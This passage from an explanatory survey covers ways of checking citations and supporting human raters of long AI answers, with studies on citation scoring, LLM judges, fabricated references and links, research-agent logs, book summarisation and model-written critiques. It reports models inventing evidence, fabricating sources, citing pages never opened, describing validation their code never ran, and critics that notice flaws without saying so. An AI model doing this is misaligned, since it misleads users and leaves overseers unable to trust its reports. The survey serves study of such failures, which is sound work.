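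A genuine quotation may also have little bearing on the answer. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, built a program that answers questions about companies from their public records and can cite only exact stretches of text. In a test on invented companies whose records included ordinary prose articles, its citations established the answer in 70% of the cases where it cited anything. For four language models that answered the same questions with quotations, the figure ranged from 18% to 56%.

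## Checking that a passage supports the claim

After a program finds a quotation in the document, a person or model still has to judge whether it is enough to support the claim. Researchers usually use a language model for this and report the results as two percentages, citation recall and citation precision.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined the two measures in a form that several later papers adapt. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims whose cited passages, taken together, fully support them. A claim with no citation scores 0, even if it is true.

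Citation precision is the share of citations that count towards that support. A citation can only count if the claim it belongs to has full support. It must also not be irrelevant, which Gao and colleagues decide with a leave-one-out test. Let φ be 1 if some text supports the claim s and 0 if it doesn't. A citation c from the claim's set of citations C is irrelevant if

$$\varphi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

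In words, the citation does not support the claim alone, and the other citations support it without any help.

The ferry memo has five sentences. They report (1) 4,100 passengers in March, the most in any month since 2019, (2) free tickets in the first week, (3) ticket income that did not cover fuel, (4) Captain Reyes's refusal to run the boat in winter, and (5) a council vote in June. Here is an answer with four claims and five citations.

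| Claim | Cited sentences | Do they support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March was the busiest month since 2019, but ticket income did not cover fuel. | 1, 3 | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| Captain Reyes would not run the boat in winter. | 4, 5 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The council will vote in June on closing the ferry. | 5 | No | 0 of 1 |
| Tickets were free in the first week of March. | None | No citation | None |

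Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. Sentences 1 and 3 both count because each is the only evidence for half of the first claim. Sentence 5 adds no support for the claim about Reyes. It gives the date of the vote but not what the vote is about, so the third claim is unsupported and its citation doesn't count.

The leave-one-out test can lower an answer's score for citing more evidence. Suppose the first claim also cited the harbour accounts, which show that fuel cost more than tickets brought in. Neither the accounts nor sentence 3 supports the whole claim alone, and the claim is still supported if either is removed, because the other remains. The test therefore counts both as irrelevant, and precision for this claim falls from 2/2 to 1/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks citations that support part of a claim. *On the Capacity of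 Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that the definition may penalise answers with many citations too heavily, and changes it to allow them.

Other papers use the same names for slightly different quantities, so their scores may not be comparable. *ALiiCE* (2024) averages precision within each claim first, so the three cited claims in the table would score 100%, 50% and 0%, which average 50% instead of 60%. *WebCiteS* (2024) computes recall as a fraction of citations, while Gao and colleagues use a fraction of sentences.

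An answer can get high citation scores and still be poor. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieved and citing it. They caught this with separate measures of fluency and correctness.

A correct answer can also have poor citations. *MMLONGCITE* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long inputs of images and video, and used GPT-5.2 to judge their citations. On questions about long documents shown as page images, one small model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, scored 55.3 out of 100 for correctness and 46.0 for citation recall. When it reasoned before answering, correctness rose to 61.6 but recall fell to 33.1, so a rater would have found its answers harder to confirm.

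### Deciding what counts as support

Gao and colleagues computed φ with an entailment model, a language model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the second follows from the first. Their model, TRUE, has 11 billion parameters and outputs only yes or no. It matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Precision may be harder partly because it takes more decisions, each of which could be wrong. A claim with three citations may require seven: one for all three together, one for each alone and one for each pair.

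A yes-or-no verdict cannot record partial support, and different ways of handling partial support give different recall for the same answer and memo. In the ferry answer, sentence 5 supports the June date of the vote but not its subject. If the judge requires full support, the claim scores 0 and recall is 50%. Half a point for partial support raises recall to 62.5%, and a full point raises it to 75%. If the answer is split into single facts, the passages support four of the six, so recall is about 67%.

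Many researchers now use an LLM judge instead of an entailment model. A judge follows written instructions, so it can sort claims into several categories and explain its decisions. It can also apply whatever standard of support the researchers choose, and this choice can change the results substantially.

### Strict and lenient support in clinical answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested fourteen models on 222 synthetic questions about four guidelines for heart disease and diabetes care. They gave every model the same relevant sections and told it to write two or three sentences, following each clinical claim with a marker that contained a short verbatim quotation from a section.

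To score an answer, the researchers' program pairs claims with quotations as follows.

1. It removes the markers, remembers where they were, and splits the remaining text into sentences.
2. An LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
3. Each quotation goes with the nearest claim before it, unless another marker stands between them.
4. The program discards quotations that do not match the cited section.
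5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then reads the question, one claim and its remaining quotations, and decides how much of the claim they support.

The judge gives each claim one of four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. The strict support rate counts only fully supported claims. The lenient rate also counts partially supported ones, so a claim that makes several points counts even if only one is supported. Both rates exclude claims without a verbatim quotation.

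| Model | Strict | Lenient | Fully supported, as a share of all claims | Strict, with Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.2% | 87.4% | 13.2% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.0% | 99.8% | 78.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8% | 99.7% | 37.1% | 29.6% |

Depending on the standard for support, a vendor could truthfully report that GPT-4.1-mini's quotations support 87%, 36% or 13% of its claims. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 5 score almost the same under the lenient standard, but GPT-5-mini scores more than twice as high under the strict one.

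The 13% is so low because only 207 of GPT-4.1-mini's 570 claims had a verbatim quotation, compared with 563 of 568 for GPT-5-mini. The pairing rule explains some of this gap, since GPT-4.1-mini tends to put all its markers at the end of the answer, where they count only for the last claim. If a quotation could cover the five claims before it, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's claims with a verbatim quotation would rise from 36% to 63%.

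Most claims that were not fully supported added a detail that was not in the quotation. In one example, Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant patient to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week. Its quotation included the recommendation and the dose, but not when to start. Less often, models made a recommendation stronger than it was in the guideline or applied it to more patients.

Many of the missing details were in the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the sections again for evidence of the added details, and a program confirmed that the passages it returned were in the sections. This raised Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. Opus 5 had apparently read the evidence but quoted too little of it, a much smaller fault than making the details up. But the program confirmed only that the passages were in the sections, so the 85.1% still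 depends on the judge being right about what they support.

Strict support also depends on the prompt. It rose by 11.3 percentage points on average, and quotations became 27% longer, when Zhang and colleagues asked for a quotation that supports every point of the claim instead of a "SHORT" one. Claude Opus 5 also writes long claims, which are harder to support in full, but it scored lower than GPT-5.4 even on claims of similar length.

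Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of them. Both accepted all 30 pairs the judge had rated fully supported. Of the 30 it had rated partially supported, one researcher considered four fully supported and the other considered five. The judge is therefore slightly too strict. If the same proportion held for Claude Opus 5, its strict rate would be about 47% instead of 38%, which is still far below its lenient rate.

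Zhang and colleagues stress that a fully supported claim can still be wrong. For example, a quotation from an outdated guideline can fully support bad advice. Support can also be incomplete even when the advice is good, because the quotation is too short to fully support it.

### Judges that invent the evidence

Those judges had only a sentence or two of evidence to read. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave LLM judges longer passages and found that they often approved the wrong one. American lawyers cite a case together with the page that supports their point. Verma corrupted real citations from court opinions and legal briefs in several ways. The easiest change to detect was replacing the case with an unrelated one. The hardest was keeping the case and changing only the page number, for example from 364 to 371. The LLM judge then had to decide whether the text of page 371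 supported the point.

Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to unrelated cases. When the citation was to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models often accepted a shared topic as support, and two pages of the same case usually share a dispute and a vocabulary. Some of the apparent misses may be correct, since the new page can also support the point. When three legal analysts labelled samples of the citations, they agreed with Verma's expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

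Verma also read the explanations that GPT-5 gave when it accepted a wrong page. In roughly two-thirds of them, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that it does not. In one case, a court had quoted an earlier ruling that statements "must be analyzed in context". GPT-5 accepted a substituted page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City and supplied a sentence about context that the page does not contain.

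A model sometimes quotes real words from outside the passage it was given. When asked about a page of *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court case, GPT-5 cited a phrase about "artistic refinement" that is in the opinion but not on that page. It may have remembered the phrase from training. It made up the check against the page, and a lawyer reading its explanation would have no reason to suspect that.

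Many of the passages quote the cited case word for word. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a substituted page for one of these passages, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught nearly all of these errors. The 92% covers only the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, and Verma does not give their number, so it is not GPT-5's failure rate on citations with quotations. The figure is also high partly because the test changes the page number, which normally moves the quotation out of view.

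Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, instructing the judge model to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page, to check the cited page and not the case in general, and not to write "expressly states" unless the words or a close paraphrase are there. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. Every model caught more wrong pages, with gains of 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs, but also rejected more valid citations.

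We calculated the last column below ourselves. It shows what share of the judge's warnings would be right if one citation in ten had the wrong page.

| Judge, on court opinions | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% | 35% → 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 36% → 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 50% → 53% |

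Verma concludes that the prompt makes models more sceptical of everything and not more selective. That describes Gemini 2.5 Flash fairly but understates the improvement in Claude Opus 4.6, whose detection rate for wrong pages rose by 15 percentage points while its false alarm rate rose by one. Opus 4.6 still missed nearly half of the wrong pages, and GPT-5 missed almost a third. The newest models Verma tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later ones may do better.

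These results seem hard to reconcile with the good agreement between judge and humans in the clinical study. One likely reason for the difference is that a judge can more easily imagine supporting text in a full page than in a short quotation. The instructions also differed. Verma asked the judge whether the page supports the claim "explicitly or implicitly", while Zhang and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower verdict when it could not decide.

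An LLM judge can invent evidence just as the model it is checking can, so its explanation deserves no more trust than the original answer. It is better to have the judge quote the words it relies on and have a program search the source for them, as Zhang and colleagues did when they searched for missing details. This exposes invented passages, but the judge can still misread a real one.

### What a single passage cannot show

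Even a perfect judge would approve some misleading answers, because it compares each claim only with the passages cited for it. If someone asks whether the ferry covered its costs in March, the cherry-picked reply "March was the ferry's busiest month since 2019" scores 100% for both citation recall and precision, because sentence 1 of the memo fully supports it.

Longer documents create more of these problems. Suppose Okoro's memo summarises a 40-page report. Page 3 gives 4,100 passengers, but page 38 corrects this to 3,200 because the first count included the crew. A claim of 4,100 passes a check against page 3. Similarly, when a later court overrules a decision, the cited page may fully support a rule that no longer applies. Verma's test deliberately does not cover this.

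Whether a passage supports a claim can depend on who is speaking as much as on what is said. In one of Verma's examples, GPT-5 accepted a page from a dissent, the opinion of judges who were outvoted, as the source of a rule about contracts. The page did not state the rule, and even if it had, a dissent does not establish what the court decided. Fiction makes this harder because a narrator may be unreliable. If a narrator says on page 2 that he never touched the ship's logbook, that passage fully supports the claim that he didn't, but on page 20 another character may find his handwriting in it. A checker that sees only page 2 can establish what the narrator said, but not whether to believe him.

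Claims about emphasis or theme, such as "the report is mainly about safety", depend on how the parts of a document compare. Ten quotations about safety do not settle this one, because the report may contain fifty passages about money. And no passage can show that something is absent. Take the claim that Okoro's report never recommends ending the ferry service. Settling it would take several steps:

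1. Decide what counts as a recommendation. "The council should price a replacement bus" might count, but reporting the captain's warning probably shouldn't.
2. Look for a clear recommendation to end the service, and stop if there is one.
3. If none turns up, go through all 40 pages and record the passage on each that comes closest, with the reason it falls short. Somebody else can then check the reasons without repeating the whole search.
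4. Compare passages from different pages. Page 12 might say that Okoro will recommend closure if the boat fails its inspection, and page 31 that it failed. Neither page recommends closure alone, but together they do.

An empty search makes the claim more probable without proving it. Suppose there was a 30% chance at the start that the report contains such a recommendation, and that a careful reading would find one 90% of the time. If the reading finds nothing, the chance that the reader missed one is

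$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7} \approx 4\%$$

If a keyword search found only half of such recommendations, the chance would still be 18%. Finding nothing is therefore useful evidence only if the rater also knows how thorough the search was.

Checking the claim that the report is mainly about safety would also require reading all of it and agreeing on how to weigh its contents. Safety might fill 25 of the 40 pages while the conclusion is entirely about money. Two people with the same notes could reasonably disagree about which matters more, so a judge should show the rater how it weighed them instead of only answering "supported".

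## Checking the sources of research reports

When an answer draws on dozens of web pages or papers, a rater has to find each source before reading it, and most raters won't open them all. The problem is worst with deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that Google's Gemini agent gave an average of 113 links per question. At two minutes a link, opening them all would take nearly four hours. Judging a whole report takes even longer. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, say that each annotator took tens of hours to grade the quality of one investment report.

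Checking a citation means answering five questions, in this order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the link open?
3. Is the page on the same topic as the claim?
4. Does the page support the claim?
5. Did the system actually read it?

A program can answer the first two questions with little compute, though not always with certainty. A person or an LLM judge has to read the page to check its topic and whether it supports the claim. Answering the last question requires a record of what the system did.

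### Papers that do not exist

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often models invent papers. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. The models had to give a title, authors, journal, year and either a DOI or a number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. A program looked for each title in PubMed and three broader indexes, and a person reviewed every close match.

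| Outcome | Meaning | Share of 24,518 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The paper exists and an identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The paper exists but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | None of the four indexes has the title | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to give a reference | 1.7% |

Fabrication rates varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated references 98.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so only 10.2% of the time, but it also declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. The five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of their answers.

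These rates may be higher than in ordinary use. For 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, so there may be no real paper that fits.

A rater should search for a cited paper's title as well as follow its identifier, because either can be wrong when the other is right. One model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A rater who followed only the number might conclude that the study was invented. Searching for the title would show that the study exists, but the rater would miss the error without also checking the number.

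Even verifiable references were often wrong in their details. The journal was right in 97.1% of them, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and made up the rest, so someone who recognises papers by first author and year would not notice. For both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 77% of references were verifiable, but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those and Sonnet 4.5 in 28.7%.

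A title's absence from an index does not prove fabrication, because an index can have gaps, so it helps to search more than one. Topaz and colleagues found 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature through OpenAlex, one of the broader indexes. A search of PubMed alone could easily have missed them.

### Links that do not open

Because real web pages can disappear, Rao and colleagues tested links in two steps. A program requested each address and recorded whether it returned an error or failed to connect, ignoring the error code that websites typically use to block automated visitors. For each failed link, the program checked whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had ever saved a copy. The researchers classed the link as stale if there was a copy, which showed that the page had existed, and as hallucinated if there was none.

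They applied this to answers that ten systems had given in 2025 to 100 research questions. The rates for five of the systems are below, each as a share of all that system's links.

| System | Links | Did not open | No archived copy | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
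| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models that do a single search (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight single-search models, so the finding is mostly about Gemini.

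The rates also determine how useful spot checks are. An average Gemini report had 113 links, about 15 of them with no trace, so a rater who opened five at random would have a 52% chance of finding at least one of the 15. For a report with one such link among 41, roughly the situation with OpenAI's agent, the chance is 12%.

The hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues report could be too high or too low, so the paper's description of them as lower bounds is doubtful. The method counts a real page as invented if it vanished before the archive saved it, which makes the rate too high. Rao and colleagues argue that leaving out blocked pages makes the rate too low, but when they opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live or merely blocked. The rate can still be too low because some websites answer any address with a generic page, which makes an invented link appear to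 work.

Combining the link, the archive and a title search separates most cases.

| What actually happened | Link | Web archive | Title search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real page was deleted | Fails | Has a copy | Match if an index lists it |
| A real page was deleted before anyone archived it | Fails | Nothing | Match if an index lists it |
| The model gave a real paper the wrong identifier | Opens another paper | May have the other paper | Match |
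| No index lists a real report | Opens | May have a copy | No match |
| The model invented the source | Fails, or opens something else | Nothing, or something else | No match |

A deleted page that nobody archived or indexed looks the same to a checker as an invented one, so the checker should report "no trace found" rather than "fabricated".

### Correcting the links automatically

Rao and colleagues turned their test into a small tool, urlhealth, that a model can call while it writes. The tool labels each link as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown, and the model can then replace the bad links and check again. They tried it on 435 questions from experts in various fields.

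| Model | Bad links without the tool | Bad links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

That is a large improvement for 83 lines of code, though the true rates of bad links are probably a little higher. The program marked between 10% and 20% of the links as unknown, usually because a site blocked it. In an earlier sample of unknown links, 11% were dead, which would add one or two bad links per hundred. The paper also gives a second figure for GPT-5.1, 2.4% of links dead or probably hallucinated, which may differ because it includes links that the model proposed and later dropped.

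The tool helps only a model that acts on its results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad after up to 14 rounds of correction.

A model can also pass the tool's check by replacing an invented link with any working one. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacements supported the claims.

### Working links to pages that do not support the claim

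A working link is weak evidence that a claim is right. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. Their program paired each sentence with each of its citations and fetched the cited page. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on the topic | Page supports the facts |
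|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A rater who opens one of GPT-5.4's links and glances at it will almost always see a real page on the right subject, but more than half the time, the judge did not find the cited facts there. Voters on Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so raters could well approve of citations like these.

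The links worked far more often here than in the study by Rao and colleagues, and newer models are only part of the reason. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1.1% of its links did not open here, compared with 9.4% in a larger test by Rao and colleagues. But they collected the links for that test from the search tool's results, including pages that the model may never have cited. A model can't have invented an address that its search tool returned, so the 9.4% probably reflects out-of-date search results more than errors by the model.

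A citation fails the support check if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it, or leaves the judge unsure, so the low scores do not mean that half the claims are false. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. The study describes 130 questions, but the shares of questions on which models produced a cited report are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each model answered only 30.

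### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, but at least 92% of links still opened and led to pages on the topic.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
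| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine mixes up which page each fact came from. That is plausible, but the scoring method could produce part of the decline by itself. Unlike citation recall, it tests a sentence against one cited page at a time, so a correctly cited sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail twice. A model that searches more will probably write more such sentences.

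Onweller and colleagues do not say how many citations there were at each depth, so the percentages for two tool calls may also be based on very few. The fall is credible because it appears in both models, but its size is much less certain.

### Tracing an error through the system

A research agent is often several agents, and an error can start with any of them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, a planner outlines the report, searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the work and writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors back through AI-Q and two other open-source systems using the log of each run. Starting with a sentence in the final report that its citations fail to support, their method works backwards:

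1. An LLM looks for passages in the orchestrator's inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the orchestrator made something up.
2. The method sets aside passages without citations. If the remaining ones are not enough, the orchestrator relied on uncited material.
3. It compares the citations on the sentence with those on the passages. If some necessary ones are missing, the orchestrator lost them.
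4. If the orchestrator passes all these tests, the method repeats them on the agent that wrote the supporting passage. It stops when an agent fails or when it reaches an original web page.

In one case, a searcher summarised pages about a new United States Space Force office for activity near the Moon and added a commitment to put tracking data into joint databases, which none of the pages mention. A researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles about the office, and the orchestrator included it in the report. The researcher and orchestrator had both reported their inputs faithfully. A rater would find working links to articles on the right subject, and nothing in the report would show that the searcher had added the claim.

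Hirsch and colleagues also sampled sentences from each agent, including sentences that didn't reach the report. The results for AI-Q are very different from those of the tracing.

| Agent in AI-Q | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of the report's errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 22.0% | None |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

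The researchers made the most mistakes but got little of the blame, partly because much of what they write never reaches the report. The tracing also works backwards and stops at the first failure it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator is blamed, so its 84.7% probably overstates how often errors begin there.

In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation problems, such as a lost link, and the rest were unsupported content. The errors in reports from TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model in every role, were much worse. About 95% of them were unsupported content, often a precise statistic attributed to a source that does not contain it.

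The tracing makes mistakes, and its label matched the human one for only 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. Hirsch and colleagues used the results to try two simple fixes for AI-Q. One told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and the other gave it extracts from web pages instead of the researchers' notes. Each fix raised citation recall from about 65% to about 70%, but the gain could be due to chance because every figure had a standard error of three to four points.

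### Whether the system read the source

A checker can also use the log to answer at least part of the fifth question. The log lists every page the system retrieved, so a program can flag a citation to any other page. Hirsch and colleagues discarded such citations before scoring.

Comparing a report with the agent's log can reveal cited sources that the agent never opened. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out 100 research projects based on published science, and kept the logs, code and data as well as the reports. In one report, the model MiniMax-M3 compared ratings of companies' environmental and social record. It cited a Volkswagen web page as the primary source for six ratings of the carmaker, but the log contains no request for that page. The agent's requests to other Volkswagen addresses failed, so the ratings must have come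 from search results or the model's memory.

But retrieving a page doesn't prove that the system used it. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator made claims about Japanese consumers that were not in any of its inputs. Some of these claims were on the cited page, so the model may have memorized the page during training. A rater who opened the link would find partial support and reasonably assume that the system had taken the claims from the page.

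The researchers have logs like these because they ran the systems themselves. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents combine the addresses of several real pages into a new one, but they could not check this because they had no access to the inner workings of commercial products.

### Work that the report describes but the code never did

Research agents also cite their own work as evidence. Suppose a report forecasts the ferry's passenger numbers and says, "We validated the forecast against the 2025 counts." A reader can't tell from that sentence whether the validation took place. The code may not show this either, because a program can contain a validation step that never runs. The execution log records which commands ran and what they returned, so it can show that the step is missing. The log has to come from the software that runs the agent, because a log written by the model would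 be another claim that needs checking.

Fei and colleagues describe a real example of code that did not run. An agent had to search for a setting that reduces errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a genuine search, but it was switched off by default. When the program ran for scoring, it skipped the search and returned a stored answer. Comments in the code openly described this, but a checker who only confirmed that the program contained a search would have missed it.

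The agents' reports often did not match their work. Fei and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and software on all 100 projects, for 800 runs in total. In 72.1% of the runs, the code differed fundamentally from the method the agent claimed to use, and in 60.5% the report contained claims that did not trace back to anything the agent had run.

Scoring only the conclusion misses such problems. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 was given a question about trade. It found the study that the task came from and noted in its log that the study's design was replicable, but then used a different measure and never ran the original analysis. The run still received full marks on every dimension because its conclusion pointed in the same direction as the published one. Using a different method can be legitimate, but the score did not show that the agent had found a suitable method and ignored it.

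To find these failures at scale, Fei and colleagues built a judge that can open the logs, code and data and run the code. On 50 runs that experts had labelled, it found 80.7% of the failures, compared with 63.5% for an LLM judge that read only the transcripts. The experts had refined their categories on the same 50 runs, so the judge may do worse on new runs.

Raters can find some serious problems without a log, just by reading the whole report. One agent reported in the first lines of its abstract that a simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling load had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. According to the report's own review section, further down, the neural network was almost certainly broken and the headline result is "uninterpretable". A rater who stopped at the abstract would not know to distrust the result.

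## Helping raters judge documents they have not read

A program can confirm that an answer's quotations and links are genuine, but a rater still has to decide whether the answer is right, usually without time to read the document. Researchers have tried to help by breaking the document into short pieces, having a model criticise the answer, having two models argue about it, and giving raters selected evidence with no verdict. With each method, the rater depends on a helper, usually another language model, that makes mistakes.

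### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, using ratings from people who did not have to read the books. A program split each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage. The model then summarised those summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and typically took four rounds of summarising.

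Raters judged one step at a time. For each step, they saw the text the model had just summarised, summaries of the preceding text, and two or more candidate summaries to compare. In the first round, a rater spent about two and a half minutes reading and one and a half minutes on each comparison. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours, and writing a summary of it took another hour.

For the final test, the researchers did pay people to read the books. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and scored its summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and more than 15% scored a 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The whole-book summaries also scored well below those from any single round, because errors from every round end up in the last one.

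One of those errors concerns *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, a character asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he was proposing marriage. Wu and colleagues don't say what happened to this error later, but under their rules it could come to be treated as fact, as follows.

1. A rater compares summaries of the passage. Nothing in the passage rules out a proposal, so the rater accepts "her hand in marriage".
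2. The proposal goes into a batch of summaries, and the model writes two summaries of the batch. One repeats the proposal. The other happens to guess correctly that the man wanted a dance.
3. The next rater sees the batch but not the novel. The correct summary now contradicts its source, so the rater marks it down as inaccurate.
4. The reward model learns from this choice, and the proposal goes up to the next round.

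The second rater followed the instructions to judge a summary only against the text the model had received. Wu and colleagues write that letting raters consult the original might have reduced the build-up of errors. They decided against it partly because it would have made the raters' task harder, and partly because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, which is no longer a serious obstacle.

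The training also treated every step separately, so a bad summary of the whole book did not reduce the reward for the passage summary that had caused the problem. Even a small error rate adds up. If each of four rounds garbles 5% of the facts it passes on, and no later round repairs them, only about 81% of the facts in the final summary will be right.

A rater with access to the whole tree can trace a false statement down to the passage where it started. Omissions are harder to catch because they leave nothing to trace. One summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also worry about books in which resentment builds up through many small details. Each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even though together they form a major theme.

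The model also added details from its training data. It put characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy into its summary of a prequel in which they don't appear. When the researchers changed the names in a Harry Potter book, it still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort. A rater who sees only the lower summaries would have no reason to doubt such a name. The rater would miss an invented quotation for the same reason, so a quotation checker should search the original document, not the summaries.

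Splitting the work can also make the ratings less reliable. Raters agreed less when they found the summaries less coherent, and the summaries got worse further up the tree.

### A model that points out flaws

A helper can tell the rater where to look for problems instead of shortening the document. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked raters to list every flaw they could find in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The texts were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. Raters had no time limit but were told to read only as much as they needed.

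Raters with assistance also saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful they were. They could adopt any critique with a click and edit it. People wrote some of the summaries to be misleading, planting a flaw meant to be hard to detect.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
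| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Raters found about 50% more flaws with the critiques and took only a little longer. The share of valid flaws hardly changed, even though raters edited just 15% of the critiques they adopted. The people who had written the misleading summaries decided which flaws were valid, so this result doesn't depend on the raters' opinion of their own work.

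Even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a summary is sound. If 30% of summaries contained a flaw like these and raters raised no false alarms, 24% of the summaries they passed without critiques would be flawed, compared with 19% of those they passed with critiques.

Most of the model's critiques were about missing information, and the additional problems raters found were mainly omissions and minor flaws. The number of inaccuracies they found rose less. This limits what we can conclude from the study about fabricated evidence, though a critic that can read the source could presumably check for fabrication specifically.

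#### Flaws that the model detects but does not mention

A critic can fail to detect a flaw, or detect it but fail to describe it. Saunders and colleagues tested for the second failure by generating two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways.

- **By detection:** the model estimates the probability that each answer contains a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.
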